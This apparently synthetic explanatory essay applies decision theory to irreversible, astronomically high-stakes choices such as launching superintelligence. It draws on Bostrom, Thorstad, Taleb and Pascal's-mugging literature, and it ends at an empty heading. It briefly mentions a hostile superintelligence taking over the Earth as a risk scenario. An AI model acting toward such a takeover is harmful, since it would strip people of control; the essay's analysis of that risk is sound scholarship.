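# Astronomical stakes and small chances of error: when to stop refining and act

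## What does it mean to keep refining before acting?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Most of its textbook cases are small and repeatable, such as whether to carry an umbrella or take a bet. But some decisions come only once, cannot be undone, and affect a very large part of what people value. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists had to settle whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would not stop. Developers of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, may have to settle whether their system will cause an irreversible catastrophe.

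People in this position can usually make failure less likely by doing more work first, but it is hard to know when to stop. One answer is that, with enough at stake, they should keep working as long as any avoidable chance of error remains, even one in a billion. Judging that answer requires some terms, most of which a single example can introduce.

### A launch that happens once

Suppose a group can launch a system that nobody can recall afterwards. If the launch works, the group wins a prize of value V. If it fails, everyone loses everything, including what they had before. The *residual error*, r, is the probability, when the group acts, that the act fails irreversibly. *Refining* is any work the group does before acting to lower the residual error or learn how large it is.

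*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the arrival of superintelligence as a launch of this kind. Bostrom grants that it may arrive through a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he expects the lessons of the simple model to carry over. That seems fair if at least one of those steps is irreversible, but the launch example fits poorly if people can notice a failure partway through and withdraw the system.

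The standard way to compare options is by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility (a number for how good it is) multiplied by its probability. Orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose losing everything has utility 0, carrying on without ever launching has utility 1, and the prize has utility 1,000. With a residual error of 2 percent, launching has an expected utility of 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 0 = 980. If a year of refining halves the error, the figure rises to 990. The gain is 10 units, ten times the utility of never launching, minus any utility lost by spending the year refining.

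The conclusion from the same numbers is very different if the only alternative is never to launch. Launching is then better whenever (1 − r) × 1,000 is greater than 1, so a group that maximises expected utility would accept any residual error below 99.9 percent. A huge prize makes people tolerant of error when they compare launching with never launching. The argument for near-certainty depends on comparing a launch now with the same launch made a little later and a little safer, because a huge prize then makes people strict about error.

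Setting V at a number like 1,000 also commits a person to a view about gambles, because decision theorists measure utility through gambles. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a traveller has no preference between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up that traveller's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same method, valuing a prize at 1,000 means having no preference between the world as it is and a gamble with one chance in a thousand of winning the prize and 999 of losing everything. Few people would find those equal, so it is hard to sincerely hold a value of V that large. Bostrom remarks that few would even accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

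### Risk while waiting

So far we have assumed that the group can wait safely. Bostrom objects to this assumption and gives the example of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation concentrates a large risk in a single day, while going without it carries a small risk every day, and those small risks accumulate. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the patient would have to survive until then to benefit.

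The risk on the operating table is a residual error. The risk of waiting is measured by the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a loss happens now, given that it has not happened yet. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the probability density of the time of failure and F(t) is the probability that failure has come by time t. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the chance of a loss during the year is about 11 percent. Adding the monthly chances would give 12 percent, slightly too high, because a loss in December counts only if none came earlier. Over ten years, addition gives an impossible 120 percent, while the correct figure is about 70 percent.

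Engineers distinguish the probability that something fails when it is used from the rate at which it fails over time. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a note written at NASA, illustrates the first with an engine's starter solenoid, which either works on demand or does not, and the second with a tyre, which runs for some distance until it fails. In another example, land floods at an average rate of once a century, so the chance of at least one flood in ten years is about 9.5 percent if time is treated as continuous and 9.6 percent if it is counted year by year. The launch carries the first kind of risk, and the world faces the second while it waits. A hazard of 1 percent a month therefore can't be meaningfully added to a residual error of 1 percent until someone specifies how many months the wait will last.

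### Repairing the plan and learning about it

Refining has two effects that are easy to confuse. It can repair the plan, making it less likely to fail, and it can inform the decision maker about a plan that stays unchanged. Bostrom makes this distinction for AI safety work, and software engineers had encountered it decades earlier. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared two ways to test a program. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults where experience suggests they are, then fixes them. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will receive in real use and waits for failures.

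Debug testing may find more faults, but many of them may almost never matter in use, and the tester is left with no defensible estimate of the program's reliability. Operational testing gives such an estimate and tends to find the most frequent failures first, though it may improve the program more slowly. Frankl and colleagues found that each method produces the more reliable program in some cases, and that neither is better in general. They measured a fault by how often it causes failure and did not account for how bad the failure is. That omission matters a good deal for an irreversible launch, where a single rare failure may lose everything.

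A small calculation shows how the informing effect works by itself. Suppose a plan is either sound, with a 1 percent chance of failing, or flawed, with a 50 percent chance, and the group thinks the two equally likely. Its residual error is the average, 25.5 percent. The group then runs a trial that a sound plan fails 1 percent of the time and a flawed plan fails half the time. If the plan passes, its residual error falls to about 17 percent. If it fails the trial, the error rises to about 49 percent. The trial doesn't change the plan, and the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is still 25.5 percent. The trial helps only if the group would act differently after a failure, which is the basis of what decision theorists call the value of information.

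For that reason, a fixed launch date is a poor plan once tests are available. The group needs a *stopping rule*, which determines, for each state of the evidence, whether to act or go on refining. A simple example is "Launch once the estimated residual error is below 1 percent." When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch early if the tests keep passing and late if they keep failing. He adds that the people in charge must be willing to let the results change their decision, a condition that a group under pressure could easily break. "Go on refining while any reducible error remains" is also a stopping rule, and an unusually strict one.

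### How sure is sure enough?

The strict rule extends the widely accepted principle that how sure one has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) points out that people demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but settle for much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects.

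Expected utility gives a formula for when to act. Suppose an act has probability r of going badly and, compared with not acting, gains G if it goes well and loses L if it goes badly. Acting is worthwhile when (1 − r)G is greater than rL, or when r is less than G / (G + L). If the gain and loss are equal, the limit on r is 50 percent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 percent, and if it is about a billion times the gain, the limit is about one in a billion.

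Rudner used the principle to reach a larger conclusion about science. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely verifies one. They therefore have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how morally serious a mistake would be. Statisticians do this whenever they choose a significance level. At a 5 percent level, they accept a mistake about one time in twenty, and according to a textbook Rudner cites, the customary levels have no rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, why they thought it was high enough, and whether anyone had consciously framed the problem that way.

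Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and leave each user to combine it with the utilities of the case at hand. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A physician may want to give it to a child and a veterinarian to a pet monkey, and the same probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. Simply accepting the hypothesis would then mislead the physician, and applying the strictest standard to every use would mislead the veterinarian instead.

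Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' business to accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any other hypotheses. But he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his own view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. In her view, these scientists cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

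Jeffrey's division of labour looks attractive for the launch. Engineers estimate r, and whoever is responsible for the decision supplies the stakes. But Rudner's worry is more serious here than it was with vaccines. If the engineers report one chance in a billion, the chance that their analysis contains a mistake may be far larger.

Jeffrey also examined a more cautious rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* criterion, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Applied to the outcomes of the launch alone, it rules out acting at any residual error above zero, because the worst case is always the loss of everything. Cutting r from one half to one in a billion would make no difference. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy but conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise. He wrote that an account of the conditions that call for it was missing.

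### Whose loss counts

The physician and the veterinarian have counterparts in the launch example, where two people can agree on r and still disagree about the size of the loss because they disagree about whom to count. On an *impersonal* view, every life that might come to exist counts, while on a *person-affecting* view, only the interests of people who already exist count.

Extinction's harm to people now alive can be far smaller than the loss of the people who could have lived later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that sudden extinction would shorten the lives of the roughly six billion people then alive by an average of 40 years. If none of them could expect to live long enough to share in the settlement of space, he judged, this disaster would be of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. But assuming ten billion people around each of the ten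 trillion stars in our supercluster, he arrived at a potential population of 10²³, more than ten trillion times the population at the time. *Astronomical stakes* refers to outcomes on this scale, many orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones.

*Astronomical waste* is a separate idea, although writers often use the phrase for both. It means the value lost by delay, while stars burn with nobody to use their energy. On Bostrom's more conservative estimate, each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives, which is still a tiny share of the whole. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry on a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, puts the loss from a decade's delay at perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of losing the entire future is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. Bostrom had also ranked losing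 the future as a greater concern than delay in 2003, and that ranking is why the impersonal view tends to favour safety over speed. But someone who counts only people now alive, and who will die during the decade, has no reason to consider the delay small.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes which option is best. Larger stakes therefore matter only when something else in the problem does not grow with them. If further refining takes a fixed amount of money and effort, a larger V will justify it for an ever smaller reduction in r, but this may not hold if refining uses up a share of V. The central question is then whether the residual error at which people should stop refining and act goes to zero as the stakes grow without limit.

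## Why would enormous stakes rule out even a tiny chance of error?

The case for letting the acceptable residual error shrink towards zero has four premises:

1. If the launch succeeds, the payoff is astronomical.
2. The right choice is the one with the highest expected value.
3. Refining lowers the residual error.
4. Waiting costs little compared with the payoff.

If all four hold, it seems to follow that the group should keep refining as long as it can remove any error at all. Suppose the payoff is 10²³ lives, the population that Bostrom thought the stars of our supercluster could support, and another year of work would cut the chance of losing it by one in a billion. That year would save an expected 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. The cost of paying the engineers for that year is negligible by comparison.

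People who reject this conclusion disagree about which premise to give up. Some liken the argument to *Pascal's mugging*, a case in which a promised payoff is so vast that it dictates the choice despite its tiny probability, and they deny that expected value should settle such cases. Others put a ceiling on utility, so that no number of lives can make the payoff astronomical. Critics most often attack the premise that waiting does little harm. Some other catastrophe may strike while the group refines, or a less careful rival may launch first. People alive now will also die before the launch, and for anyone who counts only them, the payoff is smaller and waiting does more harm. Critics also doubt that more refining would help, since another check may have no chance of changing the decision, and nobody may be able to tell a one-in-a-billion chance of error from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

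### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

The premises about the payoff and waiting draw heavily on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The paper also gives a much larger estimate of the lives lost by delay, assuming that computers could simulate people. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time. The supercluster has 10¹³ stars, so it could support 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

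His conservative figure of over 10¹³ lives a second counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. He set aside a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it depends on a civilisation being able to use all the lost resources, which no known technology comes close to making possible.

To convert these lives into value, Bostrom assumed that they would be worth living and that a person's welfare counts for no less because many other people exist or because it comes later. He thought the conclusion would still hold if the future were mildly discounted, or if only part of what matters, though a significant part, added up in this way.

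Bostrom ranked safety above speed, even though on these figures hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing the settlement of space forward by one second. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so even a slight effect on the chance of getting there matters more than the date of arrival. He estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

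To derive that figure, suppose the settled future lasts T years and is worth u a year. Raising the probability that humanity reaches it by one percentage point adds 0.01 × uT in expected value. A delay of D years loses at most uD. The gain equals that maximum loss when D = 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is a billion years. The actual break-even delay is longer, partly because galaxies last for several billion years, and partly because a delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity would never have reached that future anyway.

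The value of a year, u, is on both sides and drops out, so the trade is the same whether a second is worth 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. Only the length of the future matters, and that gives the group a reason to stop refining. If the future lasts a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total value, so another year of refining is worthwhile only if it removes more than about one chance in a billion of error. Suppose the group starts with a residual error of 2 percent and halves it every year. The twenty-fourth year removes slightly more than one chance in a billion and the twenty-fifth removes less, so the group should launch after 24 years, with an error of about 1.2 in a billion. A future ten times as long would justify only three more years.

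So the premises don't quite support the strict rule, even if nothing else can go wrong during those 24 years. Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians, "Minimize existential risk!", has no stopping point, but he presented it as a simplification. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The simplification is harmless when the choice is between a few decades of delay and whole percentage points of risk, but it gives the wrong answer when the risk is one in a billion.

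He also made an exception for utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who care only about people now alive. He thought it unwise to put the chance that some of these people will share in the settlement of space below about 1 percent, since medicine might learn to halt ageing in time. They could gain astronomically if they lived that long. A utilitarian with this view therefore has to balance the risk that they die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, and can't simply maximise safety.

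### Ruin by repetition

A different argument for near-certainty doesn't require estimating the future's value. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that anyone proposing an act that might severely harm everyone must show that it is safe, and that nobody should go ahead without scientific near-certainty.

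Taleb and colleagues take their main reason from the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table, so the risk of ruin accumulates with each bet. If the bets are independent and each carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n bets is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. With a risk of one in ten thousand, which is their example, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after ten thousand exposures and 99.995 percent after a hundred thousand. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

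But for a launch that happens once, n is 1, and the formula gives a one in ten thousand chance of ruin. The certainty of ruin comes entirely from repeating the risk. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who finds a one-off risk reasonable should find the next one reasonable too. That is a good point about policies, because a civilisation that approves every technology with less than a one in ten thousand chance of destroying it could well destroy itself after enough technologies.

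Still, the reply supports a limit on the total risk a civilisation takes over its lifetime, which is much weaker than a ban on each risky act. Ten acts that each carry a one in ten thousand risk add up to a total risk of slightly less than 0.1 percent. Repetition makes ruin certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first risk is one in ten thousand and each later risk is half the one before, the total never passes two in ten thousand, even if the acts go on forever.

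The formula also applies only when the risks are independent, which they aren't in some of the best-known cases. If the laws of physics had allowed a nuclear explosion to ignite the atmosphere, the first test under the right conditions would have done it. Otherwise, a thousand more tests of the same kind would be no more likely to ignite it than one. The uncertainty was about a fixed fact, so the risk did not accumulate from test to test. A series of different AI systems, each with its own unknown faults, is closer to the gambler's case.

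Waiting can also be a repeated bet. By the same formula, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives an 11 percent chance of losing everything within a year. Where the hazard is real, this reasoning counts against endless waiting as much as against repeated launches.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument that would apply even to a single act. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite gain can offset.

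Treating ruin as an infinite harm proves too much because, as with minimax, reducing the residual error would make no difference unless it fell to zero. If waiting carries any chance of ruin, its expected harm is infinite too, and the group can't use the calculation to choose between acting and waiting. It is also hard to see why gains must be finite. If a permanent loss is infinite because it never ends, a permanent benefit, which is what the group hopes to win, should be infinite for the same reason.

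In practice, Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to ruin that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. One objection is that nothing is ever totally safe, so the rule would stop people crossing the road. They reply that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm stays local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops. They also treat the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations. That exemption is sensible, but it is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite, because any chance of infinite harm above zero, however small, gives an infinite expected loss.

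Taleb and colleagues give less attention to the harm that refusing a technology might do. They compare people who cite famine as a reason to grow genetically modified crops to people who recommend Russian roulette as a way out of poverty, and add that hunger has other remedies, such as burning less corn as fuel. If those remedies work, refusing the crops does little harm. Their answer would be much weaker if refusing carried its own risk of ruin.

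### What surviving this century is worth

Bostrom's trade and the ruin argument both leave out what happens to a civilisation after it survives. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, considers this and comes to doubt that the payoff is astronomical, even though he accepts expected value for the sake of argument and is willing to count all future lives.

His simplest model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. And every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is then (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

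v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent a century.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

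Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is large or small. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2 percent adds only one point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only v, because the old risk returns in the next century.

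The model gives far smaller numbers for the launch. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century and a century holds about ten billion lives. Removing one chance in a billion of extinction is then worth about 50 lives, compared with 10¹⁴ under the supercluster estimate. Saving 50 lives justifies a lot of work, but not an unlimited amount. Removing a percentage point of risk is worth about five years of the present century's value, not 10 million years. Under a constant risk, we could expect a billion-year future only if that risk were about one in ten million a century.

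Thorstad then lets later centuries be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people with better lives. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might while settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. But if the risk is only 0.2 percent a century, these values rise to 49,950v and about 75 million v. It also doesn't help much to assume that people today can lower the risk in all future centuries at once. With a 20 percent risk, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45v.

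These results are awkward for people who think the danger is great. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose figures Thorstad uses, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In these models, a high risk that persists makes safety work less valuable, rather than more valuable as one might expect, because it makes the future short and leaves less to save.

### If the danger passes

The obvious reply is that the risk won't persist. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a *time of perils*, when their technology can destroy them and they have not yet learned to control it. Those that get through are relatively safe. Thorstad models this as N centuries of high risk followed by permanently low risk. In this model, reducing this century's risk also improves the chance of reaching the safe period, and this added benefit can be very large.

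The table shows his results, in multiples of v, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent a century.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
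| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

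He then examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk, and finds each too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. It might unite politically, for example, which would make governments care about everyone's safety and not only their own citizens'. But some countries already hold more than 5 percent of the world's population, so unity would multiply their governments' concern by at most twenty, far less than the argument requires.

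The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which they do and the risk eventually falls towards zero. He objects that consumption drives the risk in that model, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology, and that real societies may not spend as wisely as the model requires. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, a tiny part of the total risk he estimates. Settling other planets would probably not protect people from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

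Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining risks. He said the question was too large for the paper. But the gain is fv only when an act leaves later risks unchanged, and a successful launch of superintelligence might lower them permanently, in which case the payoff could be astronomical.

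### How likely must a safe future be?

Richard Yetter-Chappell, another philosopher, replied that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable for the stakes to be enormous in expectation. Even a 1 percent chance is enough, so it isn't sufficient to show that the arguments for a safe future are inconclusive. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the model cancels the huge payoff only for someone who thinks there is essentially no chance of reducing the risk to essentially zero.

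In an online exchange, Thorstad granted much of this. He said that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils gives safety work astronomical value on many assumptions. But he disputes that anyone has justified such a probability. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he points out that the hypothesis combines four strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years without exception. One could make countless other strong claims about the distant future, many of them incompatible with these, so most must have very low probabilities. Giving one of them 1 percent therefore requires an argument.

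Yetter-Chappell answered that he had used 1 percent only as an illustration, and that Thorstad's original paper had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive without arguing that its probability was negligible. He seems right about that. Thorstad is also right that the number needs support, but his four claims are less independent than they look, because whatever could cut the risk ten-thousandfold might well keep it low too.

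How small a probability must be to offset a large payoff depends on the size of the payoff. Suppose two dangerous centuries lead to a billion safe years, and this century's 20 percent risk is cut by a tenth. If each safe century has the same value as this one, v, then a one-in-a-million chance of that future adds only about 0.16v. If the survivors also fill the supercluster with 10²³ people, each century is worth about 10¹³ times as much, and the same chance adds more than a trillion v. Even a chance of one in 10¹⁵ would add about 1,600v. Thorstad would need the probability of the whole scenario, including settlement, to be less than about one in 10¹⁸ to reduce the payoff to an ordinary size. Those who call the payoff astronomical may have to rely on probabilities nearly as small.

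## Is the demand for near-certainty a case of Pascal's mugging?

Many people suspect a trick when an argument still works at a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and Pascal's mugging is the standard example. Nearly everyone thinks the victim should refuse to pay, though they disagree about why. If the demand for near-certainty has the same structure, we have a reason to reject that demand even before anyone finds the flaw in the mugger's reasoning.

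### How the mugger wins

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

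The trouble comes from a common rule that favours simple hypotheses when assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. In its usual formal version, each additional bit (binary digit) in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. The stranger's story is complicated, so it starts with a tiny probability. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can threaten vastly more lives while hardly lengthening the story. The number of lives grows much faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss from refusing becomes immense. Someone who maximises expected utility and counts every life equally has to hand over the five dollars. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

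Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gets the same result with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with more money the next day. Pascal sees perhaps one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times what he gives, but far less chance of getting back 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims that he can magically grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that this is true and that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, however generous. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

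Pascal was safe while he lowered the probability as the promised payoff grew. He lost his wallet because he gave every possible promise the same probability and then let the mugger choose the payoff. Yudkowsky later remarked that he would give a stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, which defeats this offer but not his own version of the mugging.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) points out that when the odds are long enough, we cannot defend Pascal's decision to accept the mugger's offer by saying that people who maximise expected utility do best in the long run. If he accepted a similar offer every day for 80 years, his chance of ever collecting would be about three in a trillion, so he would almost certainly be better off refusing every time.

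### Three probabilities in the launch

The mugging depends on the chance that the stranger will do what he says. The launch involves three separate probabilities, and people who liken it to a mugging often don't say which one they find too small.

The residual error is the most familiar of the probabilities involved, and it may not be small. Suppose it is 1 percent, and a further month of testing lowers it to 0.99 percent. The *reduction* is then 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. The last probability is the chance that a successful launch would lead to the vast future. The expected benefit of the month is the reduction multiplied by that chance and by the number of lives in that future. If 10²³ lives are certain to follow a success, the month saves an expected 10¹⁹ lives. If the chance is only one in a million, the month still saves an expected 10¹³, more than a thousand times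 the number of people now alive.

At this stage the reduction in risk is far larger than the mugger's odds, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But the reduction shrinks as the work goes on. For the group that halves its 2 percent error every year, the first year removes one chance in a hundred, the tenth about one in 51,000, and the thirtieth about one in 54 billion. The thirtieth year still saves nearly two trillion lives in expectation, if success is certain to lead to the vast future. So a demand for near-certainty starts as ordinary prudence and gradually turns into something like Bostrom's mugging. People who think the group should fix a 1 percent error may therefore agree with people who think it should ignore a one-in-54-billion error.

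The chance of attaining a vast future could be tiny from the start, as it would be for someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils. In that case, the argument from astronomical stakes depends on a very small probability, even when the residual error is 1 percent. But the case for refining may not need those stakes. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in ten thousand saves an expected 800,000 lives, which is worth a month of testing if the month does little other harm.

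A Pascal's mugging doesn't have to involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a drink, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect it. The vast future is credible here and only the chance of affecting it is tiny, so a group can't escape the comparison to Pascal's mugging just by showing that its estimate of the future is sound.

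### How small the probabilities are

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, treat this problem as one of the most plausible ways their argument for prioritising the far future might fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

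They reply that the probabilities society faces are much larger than that. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 percent or more, and estimate that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1 percent of that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt for the trip.

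However, Greaves and MacAskill concede that the reply is weaker for individuals. If a billion dollars buys a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk, a donor's $10,000 buys a reduction of one in ten billion. The nearest everyday case they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which may cut the risk of death by one in a billion, and they doubt people wear one for that reason. They tentatively conclude that our intuitions about society are right and that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. Since the donor's money is part of the same billion dollars, one could as easily conclude that our intuitions about very low probabilities are right and those about society are unreliable.

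*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* defends work on unlikely disasters with an example from aviation. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure, and any single precaution, such as a pre-flight briefing, prevents only some of those crashes. Yet people admire pilots who train hard for emergencies they will probably never face.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every appeal to a small probability is a mugging, but it gives less support to extreme caution about a launch. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a fault that destroys one flight in a million will kill people every year. A regulator who removes that fault will almost certainly save lives, whereas a group that removes a one-in-a-million chance of error from a single launch will almost certainly not change the outcome. The group may still be right to remove it, but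 it can't justify the decision by the results over many repetitions, as the regulator can.

### Shrinking extreme estimates

Some critics accept expected utility but question the numbers that go into it. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky begins by noting that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer. With that adjustment, three 5-star reviews give a score of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

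Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an act will do. Suppose that, before seeing any estimate, we expect an act's value to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Someone then estimates the value at X, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Combining the two gives an adjusted value of

X × σ² / (σ² + s²).

If σ is 1 and the estimate is 10 with an error of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error is 10, the adjusted value falls to about 0.1. Karnofsky assumes that the error in a mugger's claim (s) is as large as the claim itself (X). With σ at 1, the formula becomes X / (X² + 1), which is just under 1/X. A claim of 1,000 is then worth only about 0.001, and the mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he raises it.

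This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 3 while the claim grew, the adjusted value would always be a tenth of the claim, and the mugger could win by making a larger claim. The second is the normal distribution, which gives values ten or more standard deviations above the mean a probability of less than one in 10²³. A group that starts with this distribution has practically ruled out astronomical stakes before looking at any evidence.

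Karnofsky says one can apply the same method to the logarithm of the value, which gives a very different result. Suppose a typical act saves one life, and the estimate for the next month of testing is 10¹⁹ lives. If the two are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted figure is halfway between them on that scale, at 10^9.5, or about three billion lives. That is a huge reduction, but it would still justify the test. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions about such cases than in the framework, which seems right. People should still distrust rough estimates, but the formula doesn't show that the group can ignore the stakes.

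### Penalising claims of great influence

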